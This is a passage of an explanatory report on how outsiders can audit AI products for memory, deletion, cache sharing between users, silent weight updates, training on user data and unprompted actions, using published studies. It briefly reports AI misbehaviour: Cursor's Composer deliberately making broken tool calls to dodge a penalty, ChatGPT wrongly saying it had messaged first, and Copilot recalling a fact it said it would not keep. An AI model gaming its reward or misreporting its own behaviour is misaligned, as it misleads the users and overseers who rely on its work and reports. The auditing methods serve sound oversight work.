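If the school finds no matches and scores 203 out of 400, it has good evidence that the system does not often recall earlier sessions under the conditions it tested. It has no evidence about whether data from those sessions is retained, because logs kept for abuse monitoring or under a court order can exist without affecting the system's replies.

The system might also use the text later. OpenAI describes a memory that continually updates a summary of the user's chats. Functions such as autoDream, in the leaked Claude Code source, start only after a delay, so the procedure leaves some canaries for a week.

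A test can also miss memory because it lacks the right cue. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context seems likely to help. In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, Replika disclosed no health facts when asked for them directly, but disclosed them in every reply to tasks that called for them. Copilot disclosed the user's age only during a task. Some cues are too rare or too sensitive for a routine test. OpenAI says that even with memory off, it may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which ordinary questions would not trigger, however many a tester asked.

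Memory can also appear outside the chat window. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and found that 59 of the 83 facts appeared at least once in messages it sent to another person, although none of them had come up in that session. If the homework assistant can write to teachers, the tester has to read those messages too.

The tester should not paste old replies into a new session. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed that a stateless model can be made to carry information forward in its own outputs when these are fed back to it. The paper does not claim that today's models do this spontaneously.

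### Prompt caches and response times

A prompt cache speeds up replies, so an outsider can test for one by timing them. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on 17 companies that sell access to models.

The researchers limited replies to one token, so that the response time measured how long the model took to start replying. They compared response times for uncached prompts and prompts that might be in the cache. Each uncached prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵, so no earlier prompt could have put a match in the cache. To test prompts that might be cached, the researchers sent a random prompt up to 25 times as one user. Then, as a second user, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the reply.

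They collected 250 timings from each procedure, in random order, and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any time t, let F_hit(t) be the share of possibly cached replies that had arrived by then, and F_miss(t) the same share for uncached ones. The test statistic is the largest lead of the first over the second:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

Without a cache, both sets of timings come from the same distribution, and D differs from zero only by chance. The test does not require that distribution to have a particular shape, so it suits network delays, where a few replies often take far longer than the rest.

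The researchers set the significance threshold at 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings in each group, the probability of a lead of D or more by chance is roughly e^(−250D²), so D must reach about 0.27. For example, if 60% of the possibly cached replies have arrived within 300 milliseconds, the result is significant if no more than 33% of the uncached ones have arrived by then. The researchers tightened the threshold further when they ran several versions of a test. A threshold this strict makes sense when auditors run many tests and publicly name companies.

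The audit had four levels and moved to the next level only if it found a cache. The first two levels used a single user, first with identical prompts and then with prompts that shared only their opening. The third used two users from one organisation, meaning a group of users who share a bill, and the fourth used two unconnected users. The most demanding test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

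In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), at least one model shared its cache among all users. OpenAI's global sharing affected an embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organisation. Both companies had documented that level of sharing for their chat models, which is a useful check that the test works.

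Global sharing lets a stranger find out whether somebody recently sent a prompt with a particular opening, but not read other people's prompts directly. The researchers could not reconstruct unknown prompts with their method. They informed the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation.

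The test gave a false negative for DeepSeek, one of the nine providers without a detected cache. DeepSeek has a prompt cache, and its replies include the number of tokens that came from it. The researchers used those numbers to confirm that they had hit the cache, but the timings showed no significant difference.

### Cache isolation since the audit

Model hosts now mostly keep different customers' caches separate. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reused the timing method in November and December 2025, and also read the counts of cached tokens that some providers report. Using separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, it found no sharing between customers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but only by organisation for customers who use its models through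 Amazon's or Google's cloud.

This separation works only if the host can tell customers apart. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many model hosts, by default under its own credentials, so a host sees them all as one customer. Fahey found cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts at all three hosts. Every test prompt hit the cache at Groq, and 4.8% did at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when the accounts supplied their own keys for the hosts.

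The problem persisted the following summer, when Sun and colleagues tested 28 OpenRouter listings. One account could hit another's cache on 12 of them, which carried about a third of the traffic in the sample. The tests included a repeat by the first account, to confirm that a cache had formed, and an unrelated prompt that should have missed it. Sun and colleagues also examined five open-source gateways, programs that companies use to run their own relays, and found that none gave each customer a separate credential by default.

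The homework assistant is a relay in this sense. Its maker probably sends every pupil's question to the model host under one account, so the host isolates the maker from other companies but not one school from another. The state inventory should therefore record whose credentials each request carries. The school can test whether accounts share a cache by timing requests from two of its own, if the pupils' page allows prompts long enough for the host to cache. *KeyPooling* observed minimum lengths of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

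### Testing deletion

Many products have memory, and their developers promise only that users can erase it. That promise needs a separate test. The tester plants canaries, confirms that the system can recall them, deletes them, waits, and asks again. Without the confirmation, a failure to recall the canaries after deletion doesn't show that they were erased, because the system may never have stored them.

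Chen and colleagues built agents whose memory they could inspect, and compared several ways of deleting data from it. One agent kept both the original messages and summaries of the key facts in them. With no deletion, the researchers could recover canaries from the summaries in 21% of cases with Gemma and 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After they deleted only the original messages, the figures were 21% and 22%. The deletion made no measurable difference because the summaries were separate copies.

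Every method that also dealt with the summaries reduced recovery to zero, whether the researchers wrote new summaries from the cleaned messages, removed the affected text everywhere, or replaced the canary with a redaction mark. The deletion tests covered only 50 conversation histories, so by the rule of three the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also checked only for exact copies of random codes, so they would have missed a paraphrase.

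An assistant's replies can also preserve information that the user has deleted. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and later deletes every message that names the city. The assistant's remaining replies still reveal it, because the model wrote them with the deleted messages in its context. To be safe, the software would have to delete every reply written with the original message in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on. Ohrimenko demonstrated the problem on Gemini. Copilot told a user that it would not retain a fact, then referred to it again from the chat history.

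Systems that are good at remembering can be poor at forgetting on request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) scored several memory systems on both. With one of OpenAI's models, a system named Mem0 scored 89.7% for retaining facts and 8.5% for forgetting them.

In commercial products, the user often has to delete the same fact in several places. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Its option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. A tester should therefore try each control separately, using different canaries for each, and then try all of them together.

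Jarin and colleagues used every deletion control they could find and waited 48 hours. Before this final deletion, when the chat history was already gone, ChatGPT disclosed the fact in 35% of replies to questions that named it. Afterwards it still did so in 27%, and the facts included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and a work-visa approval. Claude's rate fell from 10% to under 1%. Copilot's results were inconsistent. Its rate went from 25% to 24% in one set of runs, but from 33% to 2% in the set with "remember" cues.

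Two days may have been too short a wait for some of these products. OpenAI says that deletions can take time to spread through its systems and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. ChatGPT's 27% shows that deletion was not immediate, but deletion could have been complete a month later. A second round of questions after day 30 would show whether deletion was slow or had failed.

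## Testing from outside whether the weights change

A system can pass every memory test and still learn from its users, because training can alter the weights without storing a note about anyone. The school buying the homework assistant therefore also needs to ask whether the model has changed since its release and, if so, whether it changed because of what pupils typed. Outsiders can now answer the first question cheaply for many services. The second is much harder, because a deployed model's replies can change for many reasons unrelated to its users.

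### Why replies vary when the weights do not

Suppose the school asks the assistant the same question in September and in March and gets two different answers. This proves nothing, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities come from a score zᵢ that the model computes for each token i in its vocabulary:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

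A model whose weights haven't changed often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which an open-weight Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

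The cause is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Each reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

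A test for a weight update therefore has to ask whether replies from two periods differ by more than replies within one period do.

### Logprob tracking

Some services return the logprobs of the likeliest candidates along with each token, and these carry far more information than the token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test that needs only a very short exchange:

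1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its logprobs. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Do this N times in each of two periods.
3. If a token appears in some replies but not in another, fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that other reply, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob over the N replies from each period. Call the two averages for token i aᵢ and bᵢ.
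5. Compute the distance S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of different tokens.
6. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real value.

The last step is a permutation test, which compares the real split of replies by date with random splits. If nothing changed between the periods, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real split should look like the random ones. The tester doesn't need a theory of how much logprobs normally fluctuate, because the shuffled data show it.

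Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in September, and −0.53, −1.10 and −3.05 in March. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15, so their mean, S, is about 0.093. If only 4 of 10,000 random splits reach that value, the p-value is 0.0004.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They gave some versions a little extra training (fine-tuning), and in others they deleted weights or added random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model yields a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

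Logprob tracking reached 0.915. A test based on multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878, and model equality testing, an older method that compares longer texts, reached 0.670. Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it is much cheaper. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sampling once an hour for a year costs about $0.14 with logprob tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers 8,760 requests, each using about 1.4 input tokens at $3 per million and one output token at $12 per million.

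The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It was much weaker on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. If W is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a model with a LoRA update uses

W + BA

in its place, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

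In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as a single full step. LoRA updates were also hard to detect with the two rival methods. The school could therefore miss training of this kind if the maker used LoRA to update an adapter every night.

### Suspected changes on live services

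Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the same wherever they run.

The researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and none explained them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

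The live alarm was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It went off only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7, and was also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The S of 0.093 in the invented example above is far below that threshold. The alarm also compared each day's replies with those of the day before, so a model that changed slightly every night might never have triggered it. A school worried about gradual learning should instead keep samples from the day of release and compare all later samples with them.

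The same caution applies to OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints produced no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true rate of large changes could still be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

A provider could also obstruct testing by recognising the letter "x" as a test and returning a stored answer, or by withholding logprobs altogether. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

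### Tests that work without logprobs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, B3IT, that gets similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. By the formula for P(i), the odds between two tokens are e^((z₁ − z₂)/T), so tied tokens are equally likely at any temperature. If a weight update raises one of the scores by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which no small sample could reveal. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update makes the odds e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one.

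Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the fluctuations from batching make them fairly common. With 1,000 candidate prompts, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints. Using five border inputs and three samples of each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and an AUC of 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers one.

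With only three samples, an unchanged tie produces the same token every time in a quarter of cases. In live monitoring, the researchers therefore averaged over the border inputs and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, so customers who kept using the old name got the new model.

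Model equality testing compares whole passages of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to 25 prompts from two sources and counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is

D = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, D is close to zero. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in 77.4% of attempts. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

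In one fine-tuning experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code and could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. This is useful for the school because it means a tester can notice that a model has changed without having to guess what it has learned.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to the local copy. The tester then scores each reply by how predictable it is under the local copy, and ranks the service's reply among the 100 local replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, are spread evenly. The prompts look like everyday traffic, so a provider can't easily single them out for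 special treatment.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one output token, earlier samples | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC 0.915; one step of fine-tuning; weak on LoRA |
| B3IT | Output tokens, control of the temperature, earlier samples | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | AUC 0.9; 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning |
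| Model equality testing | Output text, earlier samples or a reference copy | Under $1 per audit, $146 a year for hourly sampling | AUC 0.67 on small changes; 77.4% median power on larger ones |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Output text, a local copy of the authentic model | 100 requests and 10,000 local replies per test | LoRA fine-tuning within one pass through the data; weak on 8-bit quantization |

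The figures are not strictly comparable. The B3IT experiments used more models and a wider range of changes than the earlier benchmark, and a version of model equality testing at temperature zero did much better there, reaching 0.88 for $67 a year. The LoRA result for the rank-based test comes from training with a learning rate 100 times that of the logprob benchmark, so it doesn't show that the test would catch a very gentle update.

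Pupils' accounts on the homework assistant offer neither logprobs nor control of the temperature, so from the web page the school could use only model equality testing, with accounts that have no saved history. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the tools a system picks for a set of standard tasks. An examiner on site could instead compare the fingerprints of the weight files.

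### Changes that were not learning

All these tests rely on output, and anything between the user's prompt and the reply can alter it. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The host's software left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored it, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

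Users also report changes. On 8 December 2023, after complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazier", OpenAI (2023) posted that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th" and that the effect was not intentional. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI to Investigate Users' Claims That ChatGPT Is Getting Lazier* reports that the company later clarified it did not mean the model had changed itself. The complaints could have come from the November update, from the software around the model, or from users who had started to expect more. An outsider could have tested OpenAI's statement only with samples from before the dispute. Nagpaul's (2024) *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced an improvement in February 2024.

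It also matters which product a statement covers. Earlier in 2023, an OpenAI employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had said that the models in the company's API "are static". Willison pointed out in *The API does not just change without us telling you* that this did not mention ChatGPT, which he suspected was updated far more often. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that year that GPT-4 had become less accurate on mathematics within months, but they had compared versions that OpenAI labelled as different.

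On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began producing gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that offered to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". Any of the tests above would have raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug, and the programs that run the model's calculations gave wrong results on certain chip configurations. If so, the gibberish came from faulty arithmetic rather than from anything the model had learned.

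Anthropic's faults in 2025 were less obvious and lasted longer. *Model output quality* (2025) describes one bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company said it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, and that users' reports helped it find the bugs. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. A tester who took ten samples then would have had a 17% chance of missing the fault (0.84¹⁰).

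The text around the model can change its output just as much. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, went wrong three times in 2025. xAI blamed the February and May incidents on an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In May the chatbot kept bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever edited the prompt had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

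In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*.

All these explanations came from the companies, but an outsider can narrow down the cause. If a product's behavior changes while the same model stays stable through the API, where the tester writes the system prompt, the cause is more likely to be the software around the model. If the output returns to its old distribution within days, a fault or a temporary setting is more likely than training. If the change persists in the API and affects many unrelated prompts, a weight update becomes more plausible.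 Even then, the provider may only have switched to a quantized copy, which changes the weights but involves no learning.

### Canaries in training data

A stable result doesn't rule out learning either, because the model host may be saving pupils' questions to train the next version. Update dates are also hard to establish from public documents. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether developers' disclosures let outsiders tell when a deployed model has changed, and warns that the model described in the compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

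To check whether a new version has learned from its users, a tester has to control what some of those users type. Suppose the tester writes 20 lists of 100 similar sentences, each with invented names and details. The tester picks one sentence at random from each list, types it in several sessions during the year, and keeps the other 99 secret. When the new version comes out, the tester uses logprobs to measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence, and records where the typed sentence ranks in its list.

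If nobody trained on the canary, it is equally likely to have any rank, because only a random draw set it apart from the others. The p-value for a single canary is therefore its rank divided by 100. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a related measure in 2019, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A canary that ranks first out of 100 has an exposure of 6.6 bits, and one that ranks fiftieth has 1 bit. Testers can combine results from several canaries. By chance, about two of the 20 would rank in the top ten of their lists, and the probability that seven or more would do so is about 0.002.

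The canary test gives strong evidence if the tester rules out other ways the canaries could have reached the model. The accounts used for the final measurement must have no saved memory, and the canaries must never appear on a public web page that a developer might collect. The old version of the model should rank the canaries no better than chance. Many APIs return logprobs only for text that the model generates, and with those the tester has to use a forced choice between a planted and an unplanted sentence. Both methods send the secret sentences to the provider, so testers cannot reuse them on later versions.

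A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The developer may train on only a small sample of conversations, or filter out odd sentences and duplicates. A model may also be trained on a sentence a few times among trillions of tokens without memorising it. Typing the canary in more sessions makes detection more likely, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use, since pupils don't normally enter the same essay many times.

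### Membership inference and false accusations

A parent may instead ask about an essay that a pupil has already written. Nobody planted it at random, so the tester has to use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version computes the average loss of a text with n tokens:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it).

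A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, possibly because it was trained on that text. But an essay on photosynthesis that repeats textbook phrases also has a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Comparing the suspected essays with others helps only if the two sets are alike in everything except their use in training. If the suspected essays are from 2026 and the comparison essays from 2023, a difference in loss may be due to a change in the curriculum.

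False positives can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of a district's 10,000 essays, and a test detects 20% of the essays used while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The test would correctly flag 20 essays and wrongly flag 495, so about 96% of its flags would be false.

Research on large models gives little reason to expect much better. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that, in most settings, existing methods barely outperformed guessing at whether a text was in a language model's main training data. Jamie Hayes and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger attacks, which train many comparison models, can beat chance but stay below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings. Detection is generally easier after repeated training on a small dataset, which nightly updates to an adapter might involve. Even so, a membership inference result for a single essay is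 reason to question the developer, but too weak to show that the developer's claim is false.

### A product that does learn from its users

At least one commercial product already uses a model whose weights are updated from user interactions. Cursor makes programming software with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on live use by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its output.

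In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs tests to catch declines in quality, and releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so the weights can change several times a day. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

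Training on users' reactions also had side effects. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on difficult tasks to avoid a penalty. In another case, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise the model for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

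Daily tests of such a model could well detect changes, but they wouldn't show that users had caused them. A canary, or planted sentence, might never reappear even if users' reactions had altered all the weights. The reward depends on what users do with the model's output, such as keeping or rejecting an edit, so training makes accepted outputs more likely but doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce what users typed. A tester could try to plant a preference instead, for example by always accepting one of two equivalent coding styles, but a few test accounts would have little influence among billions of tokens.

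Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If each customer had its own weights, a test from an outsider's account would not show whether a given customer's model had changed.

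## Testing whether a system acts unprompted

A system with fixed weights and no memory can still act on its own, because any program that can call the model can start it. "No autonomy" is also a vaguer claim than "no memory", because autonomy can mean at least five kinds of behavior, and a product may have some without the others.

| Part of autonomy | Example in the homework assistant | Does "no autonomy" usually cover it? |
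|---|---|---|
| Starting a conversation | It greets a pupil who has not signed in for days | Yes |
| Running on a schedule | It sends a quiz reminder every Friday | Unclear, since the maker may count the original set-up as a request |
| Taking further steps after a request | A pupil asks it to check one answer, and it also writes a revision plan | Rarely |
| Using tools beyond the request | A pupil asks for a draft note to a teacher, and it sends the note | Rarely |
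| Continuing after a stop order | A pupil presses stop, and it goes on searching | Almost never |

Most assurances concern how activity begins. Waxell's "Everything is initiated by you" would still be true of an agent that received one request in the evening and made 200 tool calls overnight. A buyer who worries about that needs a limit on what one request can lead to, and a separate statement of how quickly the system stops.

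To test for extra steps and tool use, the tester writes down which tool calls a small request needs, then makes the request. If the request is to summarize one email, replying to the sender counts as an unprompted action. To test whether the system stops when told to, the tester gives it a long task, presses stop at a random moment and records every later tool call. One call may already be under way, so the tester should decide in advance how many seconds to allow for it to finish. The recording should run for hours, because a stop button may halt the text on the screen but leave a queued job running. By the rule of three, 60 stops without a late call would put the failure rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

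### Watching an idle system

Finding unrequested conversations and hidden schedules takes the opposite approach: the tester asks for nothing and waits. For the homework assistant, the school could do the following:

1. Set up ten devices, each with its own new account, and use them normally for a week. The assistant can only send a follow-up message if it has something to follow up.
2. Connect each account to a mailbox and a calendar that the school controls, and write down every standing request, such as a quiz reminder.
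3. Stop using the accounts, but leave the devices on and signed in for 30 days.
4. Record the network traffic at the router, all messages and notifications, and every tool call that the product or the connected accounts list.
5. Trace each event to a user request, a schedule, an outside event such as an incoming email, or nothing.

A schedule counts as a request only if a user set it up and has not cancelled it. An incoming email counts only if a user asked the assistant to react to such emails. If the cause of an action is recorded as "nothing", that means only that the tester found no cause. Software's actions always have a cause, and the developer's own records may show it.

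Idle devices usually still send data over the network to check for updates and report that they are connected, so researchers who study household devices record this idle traffic as a baseline. *A Haystack Full of Needles* (2020) used recordings of devices left connected but unused for three days at two test sites, and *IoTAthena* (2021) used a "silent" week in a controlled smart home. *Blocking without Breaking* (2021) describes a way to set a threshold, based on at least 135 trial runs per device. The researchers noted the smallest burst of data when a device performed its main function and the largest burst when it did not. If the smallest active burst is larger than the largest idle one, any threshold between them separates the two cases.

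The router misses some actions. If the assistant runs on the maker's servers and emails a teacher from there, no traffic passes through the pupil's device. The tester would see that email only in a mailbox the school controls.

Ten devices running for 30 days give 10 × 30 × 24 = 7,200 device-hours. If the month passes without an unprompted event, the rule of three limits the hourly rate λ to

λ < 3/7,200 ≈ 0.0004 per hour,

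or about one event per 100 device-days, at 95% confidence. Across 100,000 pupils, that would still allow 1,000 unrequested messages a day. To lower the bound to one event per device-year, the school would need three device-years without an event, for example from 37 devices over 30 days.

The calculation assumes that an event is equally likely at any hour on any device, which is not true of many triggers. If the maker messages every pupil on one day a year, a 30-day test at a random time has about a 92% chance of missing it. Adding a thousand devices to the test would not help, because they would all get the message on the same day. Other triggers depend on a condition, such as three failed quizzes in a row or a changed setting on the maker's server, and an idle account may never meet it.

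The tester therefore also has to inspect what can start an action and what that action can reach, by checking the pending tasks, the rules that let other programs start the assistant, and the permissions on connected accounts. An assistant without permission to send from a mailbox cannot send from it, however rare the trigger, so checking permissions can rule out an action that years of observation could not. The school can view the permissions on its own accounts, but it needs disclosure or audit access to see the scheduler on the maker's servers.

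### Smart speakers that woke without their wake word

Some of the most careful measurements of unprompted behavior come from smart speakers. These devices are supposed to start recording only after they detect a wake word such as "Alexa", so a recording that starts when nobody has said the wake word is unprompted.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven smart speakers, twice in Boston and twice in London, for 536 hours in total. A camera filmed the lights that signal an activation, a router recorded uploads, and Amazon's and Google's logs listed the stored recordings. The researchers used subtitles to exclude cases where a character had said the wake word.

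Averaged over all the shows, the worst devices activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour. The highest rate for a single device and show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of constant recording, but almost every activation that lit up a device also sent audio to the cloud. On Apple's HomePod, one activation in ten lasted at least 10 seconds.

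Most of these mistaken activations were hard to reproduce. The researchers played the relevant passages up to 12 times, and most activations appeared in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Playing a passage once without a reaction is therefore weak evidence that it won't activate the system.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, placed 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and fixed a light sensor to each speaker's indicator light. They replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related one. In 13 days of audio, they confirmed about 100 accidental triggers for "Alexa", almost 200 for Microsoft's "Cortana" and fewer than ten for "Hey Siri". "Alexa" speakers reacted to "a lesson", for example. Microsoft's servers ran a second check and rejected all but eight of the Cortana triggers.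 Such a check limits the harm, but Amazon's speaker had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio by the time the server rejected a trigger.

About six hours of recorded noise without speech or music set off none of the speakers. A tester who left them in a quiet room for a month would probably have recorded no activations, and the resulting bound would have been of little use for estimating activations in a home with a television. The homework assistant's idle accounts likewise need to receive ordinary emails and calendar entries during the month. Schönherr and colleagues also played the wake words at intervals to confirm that their equipment still detected activations. The school can do the same by scheduling a reminder and checking that it appears in the recording.

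The network recordings were also necessary. Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word without turning on its light, so a camera alone would have missed those uploads.

Studies that report a share of interactions rather than an hourly rate are hard to compare. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) counted 15 unintended activations in a month-long home study with 2,552 interactions, or about 0.6%. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), 1,309 of 3,667 activations in a commercial dataset were unintentional, or 36%. That dataset was used to evaluate a method for correcting false activations, so the higher figure does not show that smart speakers have become worse.

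### When ChatGPT seemed to write first

In September 2024 several people reported that ChatGPT had started a conversation with them. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* (2024) describes a Reddit user who received the message "How was your first week at high school?" When the user asked whether ChatGPT had messaged first, it replied, "Yes, I did!" Another user said ChatGPT had unexpectedly asked about health symptoms from a chat the week before.

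OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that made ChatGPT seem to message users first. It said the fault occurred when a user's message did not send properly and appeared blank, and the model tried to answer it, either with a generic reply or by drawing on ChatGPT's memory. TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* reports that some people doubted a Reddit user's account of such a chat, and that one of them showed how to fake one. But the Reddit user had shared a link to the conversation.

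If OpenAI's explanation is right, ChatGPT was still only responding to its users. But a blank message specifies no action, so the question about high school would still count as unprompted under the stricter definition used for the homework assistant. A recording of the network traffic could have tested the explanation by showing whether the app sent anything just before the greeting arrived, which screenshots and a shared conversation cannot show. ChatGPT's "Yes, I did!" is no better evidence than a system's own account of its memory.

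### What posting times reveal

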